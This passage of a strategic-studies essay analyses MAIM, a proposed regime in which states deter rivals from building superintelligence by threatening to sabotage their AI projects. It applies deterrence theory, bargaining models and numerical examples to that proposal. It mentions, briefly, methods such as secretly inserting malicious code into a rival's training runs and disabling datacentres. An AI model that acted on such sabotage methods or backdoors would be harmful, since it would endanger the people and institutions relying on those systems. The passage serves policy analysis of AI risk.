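Whether the threat is compellence depends on what the saboteur objects to. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish an intelligence recursion from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". If no state has begun a recursion, a saboteur who objects only to recursions is demanding that rivals not start one, which is deterrence. A saboteur who objects to the wider race to superintelligence is demanding that rivals stop work they have already begun, which is compellence. Deterrence can also turn into compellence with no change in the threat's wording,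 if a rival's AI research gradually becomes more autonomous until the saboteur decides that a recursion has started.

Denial in the original sense can be applied to AI without interfering with a rival's laboratories. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict fuelled by AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's alternative includes dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure, defending it against physical and virtual attack, and protecting critical services so that society can keep working through a disruption. He would add a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's progress. These measures would make an AI-enabled attack less rewarding.

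If a superintelligence could overcome any defence its rivals prepared, denial in the original sense, such as hardening power grids and dispersing datacentres, would not save them. The case for intervening earlier, by sabotaging the AI's development, is strongest for people who think all later defences will fail.

### Earlier extensions of the term

MAIM's defenders can point out that strategists had widened the idea of denial long before anyone applied it to AI. Nuclear planners used "counterforce" to mean attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Destroying missiles in their silos would reduce the damage the enemy could do, which in Snyder's terms contributes to defence. This is some precedent for treating an attack on weapons as protective, but it applies only to weapons that are already deployed.

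Zilincik and Sweijs go much further. They define denial as a strategy aimed at "frustrating the adversary's military power" and divide it into four kinds, according to when and where the frustration happens:

- capability elimination, which removes the means of attack before the adversary uses them
- operational paralysis, which stops an attack on its way to the target
- tactical degradation, which weakens the attack at the point of contact
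- strategic effect reduction, which makes a successful attack less useful to the attacker

Capability elimination, which they associate with both preemption and prevention, covers every stage of the missile example from research to decision. Many of their cases come from wars. Spartan armies raided Athenian territory to destroy resources, and Allied bombers attacked the coal and steel of the Ruhr. But they don't assume that a war is already under way, and they also include the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberweapon that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. By their definition, sabotaging a rival's AI project in peacetime could count as denial if the project is a source of military power.

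This precedent is narrower than it looks. Zilincik and Sweijs want to "unshackle" denial from its traditional association with deterrence, so classing an action as denial doesn't show whether it deters. They quote Snyder's definition under operational paralysis, which makes capability elimination a different kind of denial from his. They also observe that capability elimination raises an adversary's costs at least as much as it blocks the benefits. In Snyder's formula, that would affect *c*, the cost of attacking, as well as *w*, the chance of winning.

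They also describe a different effect, in which an adversary that loses some of its means, or expects to lose them, becomes despondent about its prospects and gives up its plans for aggression. The aim is still to prevent an attack, whereas MAIM is supposed to make a rival give up building a capability, whether or not the rival has any plans for aggression.

John Sawyer, who preferred to call ordinary denial "dissuasion", used the term "offensive deterrence" for "making it impossible for the adversary to act at all". But Snyder and Schelling understood deterrence as influencing an adversary's decision. An adversary that cannot act has no decision left to influence, so the attacker has disarmed it. Only the threat of such an attack, made early enough for the adversary to change course, can deter.

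Research on terrorism provides the closest precedent for treating acquisition as the act to be deterred. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, describes how scholars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 divided terrorism into parts such as recruitment, financing, weapons acquisition, planning and execution, and could then ask how to deter each part. Sin holds that actions to prevent a violent group from pursuing and acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are deterrence, even while the state is fighting the group, but that actions to defeat the group are not.

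Abecassis does something similar when he treats progress on an AI project as the unwanted action, but the circumstances are different. Sin is discussing a group that already uses violence against the state, so a new weapon would add to an existing campaign. A rival government building AI may not have attacked anyone, and the states around it may be building AI too.

Sin also warns that operations with different purposes can look identical from outside. A targeted killing may be meant only to weaken a group, or to change the minds of those who remain. Sabotage of a training run is ambiguous in the same way. If a government wants only to delay its rival, the sabotage is capability elimination and works even if the rival thinks its own engineers made a mistake. If the government wants the rival to stop trying, the rival has to understand that further attempts would probably fail too.

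The earlier writers therefore make it reasonable to call the sabotage of a capability "denial", but not to assume that such sabotage has whatever advantages Snyder found in blocking an invasion.

### Whether building superintelligence is itself an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a bid for dominance can be an act of war is more ambitious, because it would make the bid itself the missing attack. They were replying to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary that called the threat of sabotage coercive. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance starts the coercion, and that threatening its project can be a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power.

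Their argument is that if the bid succeeded and superintelligence did make rival nuclear forces useless, other states would have no way to defeat an attack. Interceptors would fail and retaliation would be impossible, so those states could protect themselves only while the superintelligence was still being built. On this view it makes little difference that the owner has not yet decided to attack, because nobody could stop it once it had decided.

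This is a serious reason to consider acting early, but acting at the last opportunity to prevent an attack still means acting before the attack. Governments have always had this reason for preventive war, since they would not fight now if the danger would be just as easy to meet later. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about superintelligence, they may have shown that prevention is justified in this case, but not that disabling a rival's capability is something other than prevention.

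Hendrycks and Khoja also write that states would disrupt AI projects "not in response to an attack", but the two statements can be reconciled. A naval blockade is commonly regarded as an act of war even if no ship has fired, so a state might commit an act of war without attacking in the ordinary sense. But then the act-of-war argument doesn't establish that there has been an attack, as Snyder's concept requires. It establishes that rivals have a grievance and might respond with force.

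The word "bid" also implies a purpose that outsiders can't observe. A company might automate its research to sell better software, or because it fears a competitor will do so first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If planning a recursion is a bid for dominance, then American companies are preparing something that China could treat as an act of war. Proponents of a mutual regime can hardly object to that conclusion, but it suggests that "aggressor" would describe nearly everyone at the frontier.

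Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but until norms change, a government that bombs a datacentre will have trouble persuading others that the datacentre's owner escalated first.

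Mazarr rejects the premise that there will be a decisive moment when one state gains complete power over the others. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before a theoretical advantage becomes a practical one. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that a recursion would compress those years into months. The dispute is about how quickly machine research turns into military power, and nobody has observed a recursion that could settle it.

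Another difficulty remains even if they are right about the speed. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between the two countries' capabilities is what matters. China would be in little danger of losing its power if its own AI remained nearly as good as America's. So whether an American project amounts to a bid for dominance depends partly on how well Chinese projects are going. Whether an attack is an invasion doesn't depend on the victim's strength, but the same American research could become more threatening if China fell behind.

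### Openly preventive, and conditional

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote "preventive sabotage" in the original paper, so its readers could not have missed what they meant. This is a good answer to a charge of concealment, but anyone who gives it also concedes the point about classification, because what happens in the early stages of the missile example is what strategists call prevention.

Critics of MAIM can be imprecise too. Mazarr calls it a strategy of "threats of preventive war", but elsewhere in the same essay he describes a danger of "preemptive action". "War" is also a strong word for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. A government that secretly corrupted a training run would be using a kind of force. Most people would not call that war, though it might provoke one.

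The best case for keeping the word "deterrence" is that the threat of sabotage is conditional, and ideally no state would carry it out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher allow for a version of the regime in which "merely the threat of sabotage" leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development. In that version, a state that holds back keeps its datacentres and its less dangerous AI, which is better for it than a surprise attack.

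A threat of this kind can be deterrence because it can influence a decision the rival has not yet made. It is deterrence by denial if the rival holds back because it expects the project to fail. To that extent, Abecassis's label is correct, and deterrence by denial does not require a physical defense such as a wall or a garrison.

But whether a threat is defensive depends on what it demands, and its being conditional shows very little. "Disarm or we invade" is also conditional, and the country receiving it can also avoid the attack by complying. Snyder's defender demands that the enemy leave it alone, which a state with no hostile plans would do anyway. Under MAIM, a state must forgo a technology that it might want for reasons unconnected with its neighbours. If it refuses, the state making the threat has to strike first.

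A state must also be able to show that it has met the condition by staying below the line. Otherwise, its restraint does not protect it. Schelling's gunman must be able to see that the other man has stopped. Barnett and Scher say that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's development and to be able to sabotage it.

### A trigger that arrives by degrees

Territory gives denial an unusually good trigger, although even there it can fail. The American Interest describes Russian "jab and grab" incursions and China's gradual militarisation of disputed waters as attempts to take territory without setting off a response. Each move is too small to justify a war, and a defender that keeps waiting may lose the whole area. But each move can still be photographed, and a patrol boat is either inside a line on the map or outside it, however governments decide to respond.

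The proposed trigger for MAIM is "fully autonomous AI research and development", which AI companies are approaching gradually. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models perform. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

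Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

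Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own models helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models then rated the degree of automation. Another company, or a foreign intelligence agency, might sort the same work differently.

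Even if the figures are accurate, it is unclear how near Anthropic is to the red line. In Hendrycks's example, the trigger was thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. That is well past the number in the example, but full automation has not begun in any category that Anthropic measured. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* notes that the company did not specify how close its systems are to developing their own successors. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, the investor Ben Horowitz thinks that four conditions for this remain unmet.

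A foreign government would have even less evidence. AL4 and AL5 differ in whether a human is still supervising, and the same chips would draw the same power either way. A company could also stay below AL5 by keeping a nominal supervisor who approved everything, without changing much about its research.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues more generally that states may misjudge each other's progress because computing power, chips and datacentres are relatively easy to count but may be poor guides to capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models had needed. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, and senior American officials said they had been surprised. A government watching only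 for large datacentres could miss a similar advance.

Monitoring is also difficult because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. The analysts would have many sites to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, several with more than one site. An agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, and the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. The rival has a strong reason, too, to spread false information about its progress to avoid sabotage.

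Arnold distinguishes two errors that could follow. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American agencies overlook a powerful new model architecture and do nothing until it is too late. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A government that thinks a single false negative would be fatal will accept many false positives, and so attack many projects that were not about to produce a superintelligence. Its rival can work this out and may decide to strike first to protect itself.

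Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They want states to develop ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody destroys a datacentre that runs only consumer services. Arnold doubts that the United States or China would make the distinction accurately and in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and that legal standards such as "reasonable" constrain people's behavior even though lawmakers leave them vague on purpose. States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through ongoing talks.

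They are right that a vague threat can deter, but in both examples the event is fairly easy to establish. If the power grid fails, everyone knows it. The uncertainty is about which response a given amount of damage would bring, and the victim can decide that after the damage has happened. (The grid may also have survived for other reasons, such as a rival's lack of interest in attacking it.) A court also applies the word "reasonable" after the act, and it hears both sides. Under MAIM, a government would have to judge from its own secret evidence whether the event had occurred, and act before anyone else could check.

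Abecassis worried that a recursion might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that if these proved wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. An earlier line would help with missed breakthroughs but cause more false alarms, because more projects would cross it that would never have become dangerous, like the eight harmless missile programmes.

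Their strongest reply is that inspections could let other states verify what is now a private estimate. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators and to keep publishing its measurements. If foreign governments could verify such figures and had agreed on a threshold in advance, a state that crossed it would know, and so would its rivals. The trigger would then be almost as clear as troops crossing a border. The states would also have negotiated an arms-control agreement, which the sabotage would help enforce.

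## Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a rival from building

Even if inspections made the line as clear as a border, a government could believe the threat of sabotage and cross the line anyway. Snyder's comparison between the expected value of attacking and the value of holding back also applies to this decision, with building a superintelligence in place of invading.

### The rival's choice

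Let *V* be the value that the rival puts on success. The project costs 20 and has an 80% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops it for good. If holding back is worth zero, then:

**Expected value of building = 0.8 × (1 − s) × V − 20**

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how much a government would value superintelligence or how well sabotage would work. If *V* is 100, the project is worth 60 to a rival that expects no interference. A 50% chance of sabotage lowers that to 20, and the rival still builds. It holds back only if *s* is above 75%. If *V* is 1,000, it holds back only if *s* is above 97.5%.

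| Value of success | Chance of stopping the project that deters the rival | Expected value of building if that chance is 50% | Further cost that would then deter the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 50% | 0 | any |
| 100 | above 75% | 20 | above 40 |
| 200 | above 87.5% | 60 | above 120 |
| 1,000 | above 97.5% | 380 | above 760 |

The last column gives the extra harm the saboteur would have to do each time its sabotage succeeded. For the rival that values success at 1,000, that harm has to exceed 760, or 38 times the cost of the project. Almost all of it would fall on things other than the project, so it would be punishment rather than denial.

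In the earlier invasion example, a strong local defence could deter the aggressor because it would lose 30 in fighting for a province worth only 100. People who worry about superintelligence usually think the prize is enormous compared with the cost of trying for it, which makes deterrence by denial much harder.

Fear that another country will build superintelligence first further increases the value of success. Suppose a state without superintelligence faces a 30% chance that another country will build it first and cause the state harm worth 1,000. Success then removes an expected loss of 300 and brings a gain of 1,000, for a total value of 1,300, so sabotage has to work about 98% of the time to deter the state from building. A believable promise that the other country would also stop would remove this part of the motive.

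The formula also assumes that governments are indifferent to risk. If *V* is 1,000 and *s* is 87.5%, the project has a 90% chance of failing, but its expected value is still 80. Many leaders would refuse such a gamble. David Abecassis of MIRI, who is otherwise sceptical of MAIM, counts this risk aversion in MAIM's favour. But he doubts that anyone should rely on it, because leaders who are frightened or ambitious enough may take risks they would normally avoid. Private companies also do most of the building, so a government may feel that intervening is the risky choice, since that could spoil its only chance of winning.

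### Delay and denial

In the formula, *s* is the chance that sabotage ends the project permanently. Abecassis thinks that sabotage would usually only delay it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a copy saved before it began. Malware that destroys hardware would have to work on machines of different makes run by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before it had spread far. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hitting enough of the hardware with missiles and drones would also be difficult.

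Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move the training elsewhere. It might also spread the work over many sites or put it underground.

The threat of sabotage deters a rival much less if the rival can try again. Suppose the rival values success at 1,000, each attempt costs 20, and it does not mind waiting. Sabotage that works half the time cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 40%. The rival then needs 2.5 attempts on average instead of 1.25, so its expected cost rises from 25 to 50 and the project's expected value falls from 975 to 950. If a single failure ended the project for good, the same sabotage would reduce that value to 380.

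But the assumption that the rival does not mind waiting is wrong if the rival wants to be first. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay to only the American project might let China catch up, in which case the United States would not have a monopoly even though its project survived. A commenter who defended MAIM under their essay argued that stealing a rival's model could itself count as a maiming attack, since it would narrow the capability gap without damaging anything.

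A delay can therefore take away a rival's lead even if the rival still builds superintelligence. This helps a saboteur that is close behind, but Russia would still be far behind after a six-month delay to the American project. Sabotage also works best when only one side does it. If the United States and China sabotaged each other, as they did in Abecassis's tabletop exercises, equal delays would not narrow the gap between them.

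Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a verifiable regime. They do not claim that it would prevent superintelligence forever. Years of delay might be enough for that move, but sabotage causes delay only when a state carries it out, and the threat of it deters a rival only if the rival would rather not start. Repeated attacks could therefore slow AI development a great deal without deterring anyone.

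Some methods would cause longer delays. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for advanced AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. Oscar Delaney of IAPS describes a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics and might set AI development back by years. Much of the damage would be to equipment unrelated to AI, so this would not be denial confined to an AI project.

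Delaney also suggests a subtler method, in which China inserts hidden malicious code into American training runs or simply claims to have done so. The United States might then finish its AI but not trust it with military work. In the formula, this lowers *V* without changing *s*. If success were worth only 100 instead of 1,000, sabotage would need to work 75% of the time to deter, rather than 97.5%.

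Abecassis fears that the weakness of sabotage would push governments towards punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate than credible denial. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Both are easier to monitor and disrupt than a research method, but restricting them would delay some of the benefits of AI.

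### What a rival saves by stopping

Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected to MAIM on different grounds in March 2025, arguing that halting AI development would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. Their argument holds even if sabotage works very well, since a state that defies the threat still has some chance of keeping its programme, while one that obeys has none.

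In the numerical example, holding back saves the rival only the 20 that the project would have cost, and this saving shrinks as the project goes on. When the rival has spent half the money, stopping saves 10, and the rival will stop only if sabotage has more than a 98.75% chance of success. Once it has spent all the money, stopping saves nothing, and it will continue unless failure is certain. A threat meant to stop a project in progress is thus weaker than one made before the project began, which is one reason Schelling thought compellence harder than deterrence.

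An invader is in a different position, because it may lose much of its army if its attack fails. Under MAIM, the equivalent would be sabotage that destroys something the rival could have kept by complying.

Datacentres might be such a thing, since they can run hospital software and ordinary chatbots as well as research on superintelligence. Suppose successful sabotage destroys datacentres that would otherwise be worth 200 for running such software and chatbots. The rival that values success at 1,000 would then hold back if *s* were above 78%, compared with 97.5% before. The equal-cost argument therefore fails to the extent that a complying state keeps useful AI and a defiant one loses it.

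But this extra loss again extends beyond the contested project. Imposing it would also conflict with the MAIM proposal's aim of targeting dangerous projects while sparing ordinary uses of AI. Sabotage that damaged only a dangerous training run would be more proportionate, but it would give the rival less reason to comply.

### Steering a rival towards safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the equal-cost objection and reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence. If other states threaten to sabotage especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose a less risky one. This is a good reply, because sabotage doesn't have to be nearly as effective to change a rival's choice of method as it does to stop the rival from building at all.

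Suppose the rival can either use a recursion, with the same cost and chance of success as before, or keep human researchers in charge. The second method costs 40 and has a 60% chance of success, and nobody threatens it. If success is worth 1,000 either way, the slower method has an expected value of 560. Without a threat, the recursion is worth 780, so the rival chooses it. The rival switches to human-led research once *s* exceeds 27.5%, but *s* would still have to exceed 97.5% to make it give up altogether.

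This result depends on the slower method, human-led research, being nearly as valuable as the faster one. It may be worth much less if the rival expects another country to succeed first. If a late success is worth 300, human-led research is worth 140, and sabotage must work at least 80% of the time to make the rival choose it. The threat is most effective at moving rivals to the slower method when every leading country faces it and believes the others will comply.

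The rival would also look for methods that are harder to attack, and these need not be safer. It might run its recursion at several hidden sites, for a total cost of 100. Suppose this reduces the chance of success without interference to 70% but cuts *s* to 20%. The hidden recursion is then worth 460, more than an open one facing a 50% chance of sabotage (380). It is worth less than the slower method if being late does not matter (560), and much more if it does (140). The same threat can therefore push one government towards caution and another towards secrecy, depending on how much being late matters to each.

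Even successfully steering a rival away from recursion deals with only part of the danger. Human supervision might reduce the chance that the rival loses control of its AI. But if the rival keeps control and builds a superintelligence that others lack, it can dominate them just as it could have after a recursion. The reply therefore addresses the risk of an accident better than the risk of a monopoly, although slower research might give other states time to keep up.

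Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, correctly, that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less money for research. But the rival might find the expense worthwhile. If spending another 100 on protection cut *s* from 50% to 20%, the value of the project would rise from 380 to 520. The threat would have slowed the rival somewhat, but it would also have made later sabotage less effective.

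Hardening would also be weak evidence that a state had belligerent intentions, though others would read it that way. Mazarr recommends hardening as part of a plan for avoiding war, and even a state that only wanted to finish its research would protect its laboratories from a rival that had threatened them.

### When sabotage is worth carrying out

The state making the threat faces its own calculation. Let *L* be its loss if the rival succeeds and *C* the full cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Using the same 80% chance of success, sabotage is worth carrying out when:

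**0.8 × s × L > C**

If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 100, sabotage is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 12.5% chance of stopping the project. This makes the threat believable, because the saboteur would gain from the attack itself.

A rival that valued success at 1,000, though, would hold back only if *s* exceeded 97.5%. For every value between 12.5% and 97.5%, the saboteur prefers to attack and the rival prefers to build. The rival may fully believe the threat and build anyway, and the saboteur then attacks. Believable threats can fail in Snyder's setting too, but here they fail over a very wide range, because the rival has much to gain and little to lose by trying.

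The same condition makes a surprise attack attractive. A state that would benefit from sabotage after a warning would usually benefit without one, and a warning lets the rival protect its project. Suppose a warning lowers *s* from 50% to 30%. Compared with letting the rival build, a surprise attack gains the saboteur 300. A warning gains it 800 if the rival backs down, but only 140 if the rival does not and the saboteur then attacks. The warning is worth giving only if it has at least a 24% chance of working.

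A saboteur has some incentive to announce its policy, since successful deterrence takes fewer resources than sabotage. But it also has a reason to keep quiet if it expects the rival to ignore the warning. A defender with a visible frontier garrison has less of this problem, because an enemy that studies the garrison and decides not to attack has done what the defender wanted.

Wildeford and Delaney think *C* could be far higher than the example assumes, because the victim can threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they point out that China would have to consider this before sabotaging an American AI project. If sabotage carried a 5% chance of a war in which China would lose 10,000, that risk alone would add 500 to *C*. With *s* at 50%, the attack would avert an expected loss of only 400, so China would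 be better off leaving the project alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American statements as evidence that vague threats can deter. If they are right, those statements might also deter China from launching the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on.

Wildeford and Delaney also write that the United States could refuse to accept such a regime. It could promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for China to tell how advanced they were or where to strike. They concede that this would be risky, but it would keep an American victory possible. They call the hardening "deterrence by denial", since it would discourage sabotage by making it likely to fail. This is Snyder's original sense of the term, and the state doing the deterring is the one building the superintelligence.

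Mazarr doubts that the attacks are feasible. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, so the saboteur must act well before the project is complete. But at that stage the saboteur knows least about whether the project would succeed.

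### Why the two states might fail to agree

The two governments could try to avoid all this by making a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed why rational states should usually be able to find one. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in value by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Because both would lose by fighting, both would prefer to war any division that gave the first between 50 and 70.

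Fearon identified two main reasons why such bargains fail. Leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

He illustrated the first problem with a model in which one state changes the status quo and the other must accept the change or fight. If the first state knows exactly how much the second will tolerate, it goes just that far and there is no war. If it has to guess, it will usually accept some risk of war to take a larger share. A state expanding its AI research in front of a watchful rival faces a similar choice. It may advance until it thinks one more step would bring sabotage, but it may misjudge how much its rival will tolerate.

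The rival cannot solve this just by saying what it would fight over, because a state that would never fight has the same reason to say so. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed the expected Russian reaction as "some blustering". Delaney writes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little result, and that American leaders might take its warnings about AI for another bluff.

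A warning is more informative if a bluffing state would not want to give it. Mobilising troops is informative for this reason, but it can also start a war. MAIM's escalation ladder has the same drawback. A small act of sabotage would show more resolve than a speech because it would be dangerous.

Strength can be even harder to demonstrate than resolve. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses in northeast Asia and had used it to plan an effective offensive. Fearon argues that Japan could not simply tell the Russians this. A saboteur with secret access to a datacentre would have the same difficulty, because if it proved its access, the owner would look for the weakness and remove it. The rival may therefore underestimate *s*, and the saboteur may be unable to correct that estimate without lowering *s* to match it.

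The second reason, the commitment problem, is closer to the central argument for MAIM. Suppose two states share a benefit worth 10 a year for twenty years. If they went to war today, each would have a 50% chance of winning the full 200 and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 90 to each. Dividing the benefit equally for all twenty years would give each 100, so both prefer that.

Now suppose one state is a year away from superintelligence, after which its opponent would have only a 5% chance of winning a war. The stronger state could then ignore the agreement and take everything. Even if it gave its opponent the whole benefit in the first year, the opponent would get 10 from waiting and 90 from fighting now. The opponent therefore fights, although a reliable agreement would have left both states better off.

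*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as the more important source of danger. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully might not reassure China, because the United States could be sincere and still have no way to bind a future government that nobody could resist. Delaney discusses instructing American AI systems never to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build systems without this safeguard, but he thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself so much.

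Whether a threatened state should start a preventive war also depends on how much it would lose by fighting. If each side would lose 100 in a war instead of 10, as it might between nuclear powers, fighting now is worth nothing and the threatened state does better to wait. Covert sabotage is attractive partly because a government may hope to prevent the shift in power without a war. That hope is mistaken if its opponent is likely to retaliate.

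Fearon himself doubts that AI would change the balance of power enough to remove the protection of nuclear weapons. In his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that a defender could use decoys, isolated computer systems and other ways of delivering warheads, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike in realistic conditions. If he is right, the weaker state would keep much of its bargaining power. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible.

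### Projects that a rival can see

Fearon's commitment problem can arise when power shifts on its own, for example through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. Its rivals may be able to influence that choice.

In their model, a state decides whether to invest in a new military capability that will make it stronger later. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, the state knows that investing would bring a preventive war before the capability was ready. This continuing threat deters the state from investing, so there is no war.

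Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* uses nuclear weapons to explain why the delay matters. A state may need years to build the facilities and expertise for a bomb. A stronger state that knows about the work has time to strike before the first weapon enters service, so it can also discourage the other state from starting.

Secrecy changes the result, because a state that might be able to invest without being caught will be tempted to present its rival with a finished capability that is too dangerous to attack. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment, so it may attack a state that was not investing at all.

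Debs and Monteiro's result supports MAIM's defenders on a point that critics often dispute, which is that a threat of preventive force can deter. When the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so calling MAIM preventive does not show that it is a failure of deterrence. The model also supports the defenders' emphasis on inspections, because peace in it depends on what the rival can see.

The model gives the critics equally important support. In it, the threat of preventive war deters the rival, and war harms the target much more than a spoiled training run does. In the numerical example, sabotage with a 50% chance of success would deter the ambitious rival only if it came with another 760 in harm. A war could inflict that much, but limited sabotage could not. The MAIM paper presents sabotage partly as a way to avoid preventive war, but this model suggests that the threat of sabotage may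 not be strong enough by itself.

The requirement for transparency is also hard to meet, for the reasons that Jason Ross Arnold gave in AI Frontiers. Suppose the saboteur thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival has begun a recursion. With *s* at 50%, *L* at 1,000 and *C* at 100, it gains from attacking whenever *q* is above 25%. If it fears a catastrophe worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Governments that take the danger more seriously would therefore have reason to attack on weaker evidence.

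Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the incentive to strike would exist even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. But a threat of sabotage also gives a builder a new reason to hide its work, and in Debs and Monteiro's model secrecy leads to war. MAIM's proposals improve on an unmanaged race only if inspections reveal more than the threat causes builders to hide.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to put a probability on MAIM as a prediction about the world. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and he divides the argument into three premises:

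- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney defines this as the Communist Party losing power or China no longer being a great power. He gives this premise 70%.
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. He gives this 60%.
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. He gives this 60% too.

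Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps much longer.

Delaney gives two reasons to doubt the first premise. First, even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads could deter an attack. Second, influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not notice the danger until late. But Delaney also expects China to spy effectively on American laboratories and to become more aware of the stakes as AI improves.

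On the second premise, he thinks the strategic reasons for sabotage are strong, but that officials might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. China might also hope to stay close behind by stealing American models. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier made a similar point, that governments regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a datacentre as outrageous. A war over Taiwan could change this by making further attacks on American soil seem less extraordinary.

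Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which makes a settlement more likely. China would probably also agree to restrain its own AI, since a country that sabotaged others while racing ahead would invite escalation. But American politicians might see a settlement as submission, or believe that underground datacentres would let AI development continue.

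Delaney's 25% figure is mostly an estimate of the chance that sabotage happens and works, not the chance that the threat of it would stop a rival, because his second premise requires China to attack and to cause a substantial delay. He notes separately that if American leaders expected both the attacks and their own eventual retreat, they might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly. That would be deterrence in Snyder's sense, but Delaney does not give it a separate probability in his multiplication.

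His figures also imply a 42% chance that the first two premises are true. This includes a 25% chance that the United States then backs down, which he calls MAIM. The remaining 17% is the chance that China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months, but the United States refuses to back down.

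## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

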